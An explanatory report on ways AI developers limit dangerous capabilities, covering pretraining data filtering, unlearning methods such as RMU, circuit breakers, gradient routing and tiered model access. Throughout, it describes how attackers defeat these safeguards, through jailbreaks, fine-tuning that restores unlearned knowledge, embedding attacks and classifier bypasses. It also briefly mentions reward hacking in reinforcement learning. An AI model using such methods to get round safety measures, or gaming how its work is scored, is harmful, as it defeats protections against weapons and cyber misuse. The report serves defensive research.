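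Resistance to fine-tuning matters less for a hosted model than for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, because someone who bypasses a hosted model's content filter usually can't change its weights. It still matters if someone steals the weights. It is also evidence that a jailbreak won't elicit the dangerous knowledge, since a prompt is unlikely to bring out knowledge that long retraining can't easily restore.

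The team also tried to improve on filtering by adding false documents about biological threats to the training data. This failed and often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false documents made the models more familiar with biology in general and so better at guessing. A developer is probably better off removing dangerous text than adding false text.

These results come from models that are small by current standards and were trained until they scored about 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test. The results also cover factual questions, not the planning and laboratory work that a real attack would need.

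### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter must keep or discard each document whole, even a newspaper article on drought that contains two sentences about a disease. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) argues that models learn from such fragments, and gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some basic French from short quotations in English documents. To catch every fragment, a document filter would have to discard a lot of harmless text.

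Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead. They tried to exclude medicine while keeping biology, because the models they could train were too small to test meaningfully on dangerous skills. To label tokens, they used a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into features with recognisable meanings, and marked the tokens that strongly activated medical features. They then trained a small classifier on those labels so that they could label the whole training set with little compute. The developer can let the model read a flagged token without training it to predict that token, or can replace the token with a blank placeholder.

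They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and measured each one's loss on medical text, meaning how badly it predicted that text. They expressed the effect of filtering as a slowdown:

slowdown = (computation used to train the filtered model) / (computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss)

For the largest models, replacing tokens gave a slowdown by a factor of over 7,000, compared with around 30 for filtering documents. Both slowdowns grew with model size because filtered models improved at medicine more slowly than unfiltered ones as training increased.

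Even with a slowdown of 7,000, a very large filtered model could still know some medicine. Suppose a developer trained one with a million times as much computation as the largest in the study, and the slowdown was still 7,000. Its medical loss would match that of an unfiltered model trained with about 140 times as much computation as the study's largest. The slowdown would probably be greater if the trend continued, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that the filter missed.

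The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exam benchmarks. Their written answers to health questions were often fluent nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The models did slightly worse in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and showed no measurable loss in other sciences or the humanities. Across many settings, token filtering reduced biology performance less than document filtering did for the same reduction in medical performance.

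When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to the labels, even small increases made filtering much less effective. Without any added errors, the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of test tokens. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious. With enough training, a large model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left, but removing so much makes it somewhat worse at everything.

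Their fine-tuning results are less favourable to document filtering than those of O'Brien and colleagues. For the largest models, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo token replacement as to undo RMU, a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as many to undo document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found document filtering more than ten times as resistant as the alternatives they tried. The two teams used different subjects, model sizes and measures of recovery, so it is hard to say which result would apply to a new model.

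### What AI companies have reported

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic, compares pairs of models trained with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Removing the text lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. Guessing gives 25%, so the lead over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on harmless subjects, including ordinary chemistry and biology, didn't fall significantly.

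The effect is much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*, since two thirds of the measurable knowledge remained. One possible reason is that O'Brien and colleagues chose to err on the side of removing too much. The Anthropic model also started close to chance, which left little room to measure a drop. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning or information in the prompt could restore the lost knowledge.

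The researchers compared several classifiers on artificial documents written by a language model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best. It was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used it to double-check documents flagged by a smaller classifier. The resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the small classifier alone worked better. A developer therefore can't rely on a classifier's accuracy on labelled examples, and has to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether the filter works.

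Other companies have disclosed less. OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), mentions filtering harmful pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies keep their pretraining methods secret because of competition and copyright concerns. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the frontier developers who mentioned such filtering had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

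A buyer can learn little from the word "filtering" alone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from Beam's pretraining text, and leaves filtering tailored to individual harms for the future. Someone judging a deployment should ask which subjects the developer excluded and whether anyone tested the finished model's knowledge of them.

### Hacking and ordinary programming

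In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to filter hacking skill out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large open-weight model. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related material during development but kept general coding material. On an internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company had verified the figures.

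If they are right, the filtered model could still do about nine tenths of what the unfiltered version could. It also outperformed its predecessor, so other improvements in training more than made up for the loss. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* puts the filtered model only a few points behind Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 on one important cyber benchmark.

This was only a partial test of pretraining filtering, however. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes the model as a further-trained version of the existing Kimi K3. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed the material from mid-training, a later stage that uses more specialised text, and from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. Kimi K3.1 Pro would therefore have kept whatever Kimi K3 learned about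 hacking in pretraining. A model trained from scratch without the material might have been worse at hacking.

Cyber skill will probably still be difficult to remove. Finding a vulnerability requires reading code closely and working out how it could fail, as does debugging. Removing every document that teaches this would make the model a bad programmer. By contrast, a model can know a lot of biology without knowing how a particular virus was altered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

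O'Brien (2026) writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of short posts, that attack skills could well be difficult to separate from ordinary software engineering, but says he had expected the same of biology. For now, a designer worried about cyberattacks shouldn't assume that filtering the training data has greatly reduced the harm from a bypass.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, asking each question with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Models that had also undergone circuit breaking mostly failed to use it, but fine-tuning overcame that protection too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) predicts the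 same weakness in a related method, which confines dangerous knowledge to a removable part of the model.

The test was deliberately easy, since even a non-expert could find the answer in the abstract. It shows that missing facts are simple to replace one at a time, but not that a filtered model could combine dozens of papers into a workable plan, which would require more background knowledge and better judgement about which papers to trust.

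How much this weakness matters depends on the attacker. Someone who already has the right papers can paste them into the prompt, so filtering the training data only adds some effort. A novice may not know what to look for, so a model that lacks the knowledge is an obstacle, unless it has a search tool and can find the papers. Filtering the data therefore protects much better in a deployment that also restricts search.

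In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues played down the risk that a filtered model could use search to find the missing information, because a person could find it with a search engine anyway. O'Brien has since changed his mind. He writes that he was thinking too much about the chatbots of the time, and that although he can program, he now gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. Much of what a model enables people to do comes from its work with information, and filtering out facts leaves most of that ability in place. He now considers filtering insufficient on its own for open-weight models and worries that his paper made it look too promising.

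A commenter on O'Brien's posts raised the related objection that a model with good general knowledge of physics and chemistry might work out the missing facts from first principles, especially if a user described the goal without naming it. Preventing this would mean removing the general knowledge or weakening the model's reasoning, and either would ruin the model for legitimate users. The models in these experiments were too weak to settle whether the objection is right, but it becomes more serious as reasoning improves.

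Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering the training data may make an attack easier to detect even when it doesn't prevent it. A model that has to work through an unfamiliar subject will produce a long chain of reasoning, which gives a classifier more evidence than a short answer recalled from memory. This helps only if the developer monitors the reasoning.

The weakness can also be useful to a company that hosts its own model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a database of the excluded material, which the model can consult when it answers them. If the database verifies each user's identity, the model could use the material to help a vaccine researcher but would still lack that knowledge when an anonymous user bypassed the content filter.

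### Facts and behaviour

Filtering works much less well against undesirable propensities, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which researchers removed toxic and other harmful text before training. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on the models from one study and found that filtering didn't consistently make them harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour.

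The earlier researchers concluded that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is true of propensities but not of precise knowledge. A model can write an insult without special facts, by drawing on ordinary words and quarrels. But a particular laboratory technique may appear in only a handful of documents, and a model that hasn't seen them can't easily guess it. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results.

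If a subject is left out of the training data, it is unclear whether a model can still learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. Models trained with token replacement refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only has to detect unfamiliar words, which is easier than judging whether a familiar sentence is toxic. Models trained with document filtering did badly, refusing harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

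The filtered models were also poor at telling one excluded subject from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removed both could probably teach the model to refuse both, but would have trouble teaching it to refuse only one.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping the hazardous sentences and putting a marker in front of them during training, so that the model learns which material to refuse. This preserves more of the neighbouring science than deletion does and may well produce better refusals. But the model still learns the dangerous material, and Chen and colleagues point out that a jailbreak might extract it. Marking may therefore make harmful requests less likely to succeed, but it doesn't reduce the harm when one does.

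### The cost of a mistake

A developer can correct an overcautious content filter by changing its threshold. Mistakes in the training data are much harder to fix, and developers often discover them only after the model is finished.

If the filter removed too much, the developer can train the model further on the missing text. Rathi and Radford found that most of the effect of filtering appears early in training, and conclude that a developer could restore dual-use knowledge fairly efficiently, for example to make a second version for trusted users. This would be much more expensive for an attacker. However, someone has to notice the gap first. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't measure. A toxicologist who gets vague answers may conclude that the model is bad at toxicology.

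If the filter removed too little, or a subject that looked harmless when training began later turns out to be dangerous, the only complete remedy is to filter the data again and repeat the pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, repeating the pretraining would take over a hundred times as much computation as the filtering did. Retraining an open-weight model also doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. A developer who can't afford to retrain has to try unlearning, and a company that licenses someone else's model can't filter the pretraining data at all.

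## Removing or locking a capability in a trained model

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so it usually costs far less than filtering the data and training again. The developer fine-tunes the model to make it bad at a chosen subject while trying to preserve its other abilities. Published methods do well on ordinary tests, but most hide knowledge instead of removing it, and a little further training brings it back. Confining a subject to a separate part of the model, which the developer can delete or withhold, has held up better. But developers have to plan for this before pretraining, and researchers have tried it only on fairly small models.

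### Unlearning with RMU

An unlearning method has to damage the target knowledge and preserve everything else. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced the best-known method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), along with the WMDP questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry.

RMU works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. The developer collects some dangerous text and some harmless text, keeps a frozen copy of the original model, and trains the model to minimise

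loss = ‖h(dangerous) − target‖² + α × ‖h(harmless) − h₀(harmless)‖²

h stands for the activations at one layer of the model in training, and h₀ for those of the frozen copy. The first term pushes the activations for dangerous text towards a target that carries no useful information. The second keeps the activations for harmless text where they were. A larger α protects general ability better but weakens the unlearning. An early version of the method, called CUT, took its target from the difference between the activations for "you are a novice" and "you are an expert" in a subject. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* uses a random direction instead and calls the method RMU.

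Li and colleagues tested the early version on Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biosecurity questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. On the larger Yi-34B, biosecurity accuracy fell from 76.3% to 30.9% and MMLU accuracy from 72.9% to 69.0%.

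The training also damaged some harmless knowledge. Zephyr-7B kept its college biology and computer science but lost much of its introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that a company serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists. They didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

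Two checks suggested the knowledge was really gone. A small classifier trained to read the right answers from the model's activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated search ran for more than seven hours without finding a jailbreak, although the same search had found one for the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps. But the search covered only one question from each subject.

The low biosecurity score of 29.3% may be a sign that the unlearned model could no longer process the questions properly, since a model without the facts can still beat guessing, for example by picking the longest answer. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports this explanation. It reports that RMU works partly by adding a large amount of junk to the model's activations. Removing the junk made the model coherent again and recovered much, but not all, of its hazardous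 knowledge. The junk would also explain why a classifier applied to the activations found so little.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breaking aims to stop a harmful answer while the model is producing it. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou and colleagues (2024) trained models such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct to redirect their activations when those activations begin to represent harmful content, which disrupts the rest of the answer. As in RMU, a second part of the training preserves the model's behaviour on harmless text.

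Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers, which are part of the model's weights, with a probe, a separate detector that reads the activations and halts the model if it detects harm. Both respond to what the model is processing, so a disguise that fooled the input filter may stop working once the model starts to write attack code. They probably do little against a user who splits an attack into harmless-looking parts.

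Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, defeated circuit breakers in every test by altering the numbers that a model receives in place of words. Only someone with the model's weights can do this. Fine-tuning also removes the protection easily, as the comparison with data filtering showed. Circuit breaking is therefore better suited to hosted models, where it can still help when a user pastes dangerous information into the prompt.

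### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal precisely. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the removal is complete, the final weights don't depend on which year is correct, so nobody could work out the answer by studying them. Formally, the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero.

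Nobody can directly calculate whether unlearned facts remain in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger checked indirectly. They collected facts where knowing one doesn't help in guessing another, such as the years of various twentieth-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. The retraining couldn't teach the model those 157 answers, so any it then got right must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

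They tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, mainly on Llama 3 8B, and measured

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. This rate slightly overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions and the unlearned model scored 53% after retraining, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the model would have regained only 80% of the original's lead over guessing. Even so, most of the knowledge was still there. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery. In one test, retraining recovered much of the target knowledge even though RMU had cut accuracy on other subjects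 to 25%.

The methods did better on invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three kept the recovery rate below 35%, but RMU did not. Showing that a model can forget newly taught facts is therefore weak evidence that it can forget what it learned in pretraining.

Failing this test is strong evidence that a method only hides knowledge. A method could still pass without removing the knowledge if it hid each fact separately, because retraining on some facts would then not expose the others. The test also doesn't work for skills such as coding, which are hard to divide into independent pieces, so it can't show whether a developer has removed a model's ability to hack.

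Łucki and colleagues (2024) use similar reasoning in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Most of their recovery methods leave the weights unchanged, so any knowledge these methods recover must have survived the unlearning. Their fine-tuning mostly uses small or unrelated datasets that couldn't teach the model anything dangerous.

Newer methods have not solved the problem. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined six methods and concluded that unlearning tends either to leave knowledge recoverable or to damage the model too much. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review from August 2026, reports that attackers have consistently undone the best methods within dozens of fine-tuning steps.

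Complete removal might not protect against fine-tuning either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives examples in which a model contains no information about the excluded data but learns it in a single training step. It also points out that models with identical behaviour can learn at different speeds. For example, suppose a toy model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. The output equals the input both when a = b = 1 and when a = 10 and b = 0.1. But a small training step changes the output in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second, so the second model initially learns about 50 times as fast.

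An attacker can't extract knowledge that a model doesn't have, but one with training data can teach it to the model again. Developers can find out how long this retraining takes only by trying it.

### Distilling an unlearned model

Lee, Foote and colleagues showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) that a model can behave almost exactly as if it had forgotten something and still retain it. They trained one model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on both languages until their outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, so some of its Korean must have survived.

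Lee and colleagues also used distillation, training a new model from random weights to imitate the outputs of the English-only one. The new model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. This suggests that developers can make unlearning last by applying an ordinary unlearning method and then distilling the resulting model into a new one. The new model copies the behaviour without the knowledge hidden in the old weights. In some of their tests, it resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on filtered data.

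Training a new model this way is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which partly damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

If α is 0, the weights don't change, and if α and β are both 1, the model starts again from random weights. Raising α makes the removal more durable but the repair longer. In tests on Korean and on multiplication and division, the strongest setting produced a model as resistant as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

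UNDO did less well on dangerous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and tested it on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions. It slowed relearning but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, a trade-off similar to that of other unlearning methods. They suspect the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. A developer with more computing power might do better, but they didn't test this.

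A method that takes 60–80% as much compute as retraining saves little for someone who only wants to fix a finished model. But companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and unlearning the dangerous subject before distilling adds little compute and may well make the removal last longer.

### Confining a skill to removable parameters

Gradient routing controls where a model stores what it learns about a dangerous subject. Normally, each training example slightly changes parameters throughout the model. With gradient routing, examples about the dangerous subject mainly or exclusively change a reserved set of parameters, which the developer can later delete or withhold.

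*Beyond Data Filtering* tests a version called selective gradient masking. Examples labelled dangerous change only the reserved parameters during training. For examples labelled harmless, training switches those parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Examples without a clear label train the whole model as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

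The main advantage over data filtering is that labelling mistakes do less damage. Once the reserved parameters specialise in a subject, unlabelled examples of it mostly change those parameters too. The researchers showed this by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. In one run, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If a data filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

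The researchers also removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 350 fine-tuning steps to restore it, the same number as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. Restoring it after RMU took 50 steps. The researchers' method slowed training on general knowledge by 5 or 6%.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends gradient routing to several subjects at once with a method called GRAM, which adds a small module for each subject to every layer, alongside a large shared core. When the model trains on virology papers, for example, it uses both the core and the virology module. Training always updates the module but only sometimes updates the core, so knowledge of virology collects mainly in the module. The operator can later switch on any combination of modules, so one training run with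 four modules gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. Data filtering would require a separate run for each version.

Roland and colleagues tested an 800-million-parameter GRAM model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a module made the model about as bad at that subject as filtering the subject out of the training data would have. When they repeated the experiment with labels for only half of the training data, the GRAM model with its modules off predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for data filtering.

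Much of a small model's ability to predict a virology paper probably comes from general English, which could explain a figure as high as 60% on a subject the model is supposed to lack. In another experiment, with complete labels and models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the larger GRAM models fell further behind ordinary models on the removed subjects.

| Method | Subject removed | Model size (parameters) | Resistance to fine-tuning |
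|---|---|---|---|
| RMU and two other unlearning methods | Facts from pretraining | 8 billion | At least 88% of accuracy recovered |
| Unlearning, then distillation into a new model | Korean | 100 million | Sometimes close to filtered data |
| UNDO | WMDP biology and cybersecurity | About 2 billion | Better than unlearning alone, with some general loss |
| Selective gradient masking | Biology | 254 million | 350 steps, compared with 50 for RMU |
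| GRAM | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | 50 million to 5 billion | Close to filtered data against a small attack |

The attack on GRAM used only about 0.5 million tokens, compared with 92 million in the Wikipedia experiment. Roland and colleagues say it represents a limited attacker, and they expect a larger attack to recover part of the removed capability. They measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could carry out dangerous tasks. They also did not test whether the separation survives the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

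*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) provides some early evidence on routing during reinforcement learning, one kind of later training. In small test environments, routing eliminated reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how work is scored) from the version of the model meant for deployment. Skill at computer hacking would probably be much harder to isolate, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that heavily overlapping capabilities may be impossible to separate by any method.

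One proposal is to switch on dual-use modules only in authorised deployments. *Beyond Data Filtering* similarly proposes two versions of one model, a complete one for trusted users and one without the parameters reserved for dual-use knowledge for everyone else. Like other limits based on who the user is, this one still works when the content filter is bypassed if the operator verifies users independently of the filter. A virology module that is switched off takes no part in producing the answer, however the user words the request.

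Roland and colleagues say that using GRAM in production would take significant engineering. They also tested a simpler approach, which trains a model without the sensitive subjects and then trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for each one. This worked about as well as GRAM with one adapter switched on, but worse with several. It may be good enough for a company that needs only one restricted subject.

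### Prompt access, fine-tuning access and the weights

The tamper resistance a deployment needs depends on what its attackers can change. Hiding the knowledge isn't always enough, even against an ordinary user of a hosted model, who can only send prompts. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested RMU and another method, and found that rewording a question or adding five examples could raise accuracy more than tenfold. On a four-option test, accuracy can rise that much only if it starts below 10%, which is worse than guessing. Some of the increase may therefore have come from the model giving coherent answers again, not from recovered knowledge. Still, an unlearned model's failure on a standard test doesn't show that prompts can't recover the knowledge.

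A company that hosts its own model can also suppress knowledge while the model runs, without changing the weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) does this by redirecting activations. It reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while the model's MMLU score fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. These results are about as good as those of the early version of RMU on the same model. But the restriction exists only on the company's servers, so it wouldn't protect a stolen copy.

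Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data, which can change what the model knows even though the company keeps the weights. Checking customers' data for dangerous material isn't enough, because Doshi and Stickland found that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore unlearned knowledge. A customer with a harmless dataset might undo the protection by accident.

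The company can respond by reapplying the unlearning before it deploys the customer's model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tests this with a method called K-FADE. Full fine-tuning undoes K-FADE, as it does earlier methods, but the developer can save the change that K-FADE made to the weights and add it back after the fine-tuning. This preserved the unlearning much better with K-FADE than with other methods. The company should also retest every fine-tuned model for the forbidden knowledge. Limiting the length of each training job makes even moderate tamper resistance useful. For example, a limit of 100 steps would have stopped the attack on selective gradient masking in the Wikipedia experiment well before full recovery, but not the attack on RMU.

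Anyone who has the weights, including anyone who downloads an open-weight model, can train the model for as long as they like, and the developer can't add the protection back. Claims that a method withstands such attackers warrant caution, because researchers have tested different methods against different attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) is meant to correct this with a common set of tests, and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. Selective gradient masking's sevenfold advantage over RMU means an attack takes more effort, but a determined attacker with suitable training text could probably still succeed.

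A developer who releases a modular model openly can delete the dangerous modules first, so downloaders would have to rebuild the knowledge from their own data. Theft from a hosted service is harder to guard against, because the company has to keep the modules to serve its trusted users. If it stored them apart from the core, on servers with tighter access, a thief who copied only the public model would not get them.

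## Choosing which model each user reaches

A company that can't remove a dangerous capability from its best model can still restrict who can use that capability. It can give the public a weaker model and keep the stronger one for approved users, or it can give everyone the same underlying model and put stricter filters in front of the public version. Ordinary users may hardly notice the difference, but an attacker who defeats every safeguard on the public version gets only the weaker model under the first approach and the company's best model under the second.

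### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks when nobody tried to evade the classifiers. Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, according to The Decoder. Because the weights are shared, Fable 5 has the same skills, and its safeguards keep the public from using them.

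Anthropic's own account suggests that a complete bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would give an attacker something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic says that in the more than 95% of sessions that involved no fallback, Fable 5's performance was "effectively the same as that of Mythos 5". A request that the classifiers miss also triggers no fallback, so Fable 5 answers it with its full capability unless the model itself refuses.

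Anthropic was describing ordinary sessions, however, and jailbroken ones may go less well for an attacker. The disguise could reduce the model's performance, although Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that strong models lose little. The bypass also has to work at every step of a long attack. At launch, Anthropic had not seen a jailbreak succeed on complex, realistic tasks. It had tested an automated attacker that could restart and rewind over 400 turns, but mostly on simple tasks such as encrypting files on a remote server. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief period of testing.

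A bypass may also remove the safeguards for only one subject. Anthropic gave its cybersecurity partners Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, while its planned programme for biologists would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the cyber ones. Mythos-level capability is therefore a sensible worst case within a subject, but it is a poor guide to a narrow bypass such as the one Amazon researchers found, because weaker models could reproduce the results.

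If the public model had been weaker, the worst case would have been milder. Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, scored 40% on ExploitBench, about half of Mythos 5's score. The harm might not have fallen by half, though, because the exploits that only the stronger model can write may well be the most damaging.

Restricting the public to Opus 4.8 would also have denied the better model to everyone with harmless work. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that the practical alternative to sending users to Opus 5% of the time was sending them there 100% of the time. This is a good answer to users who find the filter annoying, but it is less convincing as a safety argument, because if the public had only Opus, no bypass could have given them the hacking skills of Mythos 5.

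### OpenAI's cyber tiers

OpenAI restricts hacking help partly with filters and partly with separate models. In August 2026 it divided Daybreak, its programme for approved security workers, into two tiers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen general users' cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red also offers models that OpenAI trained for security work. OpenAI measured how many sensitive requests, such as requests for exploit chains, were completed under each arrangement.

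| Model | Access | Sensitive requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95% |

Removing the filter made almost no difference because Sol itself still refused, so an attacker who bypassed only the filter would have gained very little on these requests. But the completion rate depends on how often a model refuses as well as on its skill. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on Sol and trained it to refuse less, as Shivam reports in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*. Much of the jump from 2% to 95% is therefore probably due to fewer refusals, and a jailbreak that overcame both the filter and Sol's refusal training might achieve much of that increase.

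GPT-6 Astra followed in September and was OpenAI's first model at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that general users could ask Astra to review code for security but not to create exploits. OpenAI planned to open advanced security work to a group of testers first and to Daybreak Blue later.

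Astra was also unavailable on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, as Gulf News reports in *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Users on those plans got a weaker model, but an attacker could reach Astra by paying for a more expensive plan.

Giving the public a weaker model limits the harm from a bypass only while that model stays weak. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research, to selected Daybreak Red customers. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. Android Central reports a score of 42.4% for Astra. If the two runs are comparable, someone who completely bypassed Astra's safeguards would have a model that scored 87% as high as the restricted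 one. That model would also be well ahead of GPT-5.6-Cyber, which scored 32.1% and which OpenAI had restricted to approved users less than a month before it released Astra.

### What happens to a flagged request

When classifiers flag a request to Fable 5 or 5.1, an Opus model usually answers instead, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results, stored memory and content from connected services, so a document the user didn't write can trigger a block.

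The subject determines which model takes over. Anthropic also runs classifiers on its newer Opus models, as the company explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Flagged subject | From Fable 5 or 5.1 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
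| Development of frontier language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's reasoning to train a rival | An Opus model | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

Anthropic sets these rules by what each model can do. It judges Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at long biological research projects, so Opus 5 is allowed to answer biology questions that Fable isn't. Opus 5.5 is better at biology than Opus 5 and has classifiers similar to Fable's. In cybersecurity, even Opus 5 is strong enough to need a fallback, so flagged requests go to Opus 4.8. A single fallback model for every subject would be too strong for some subjects or needlessly weak for others.

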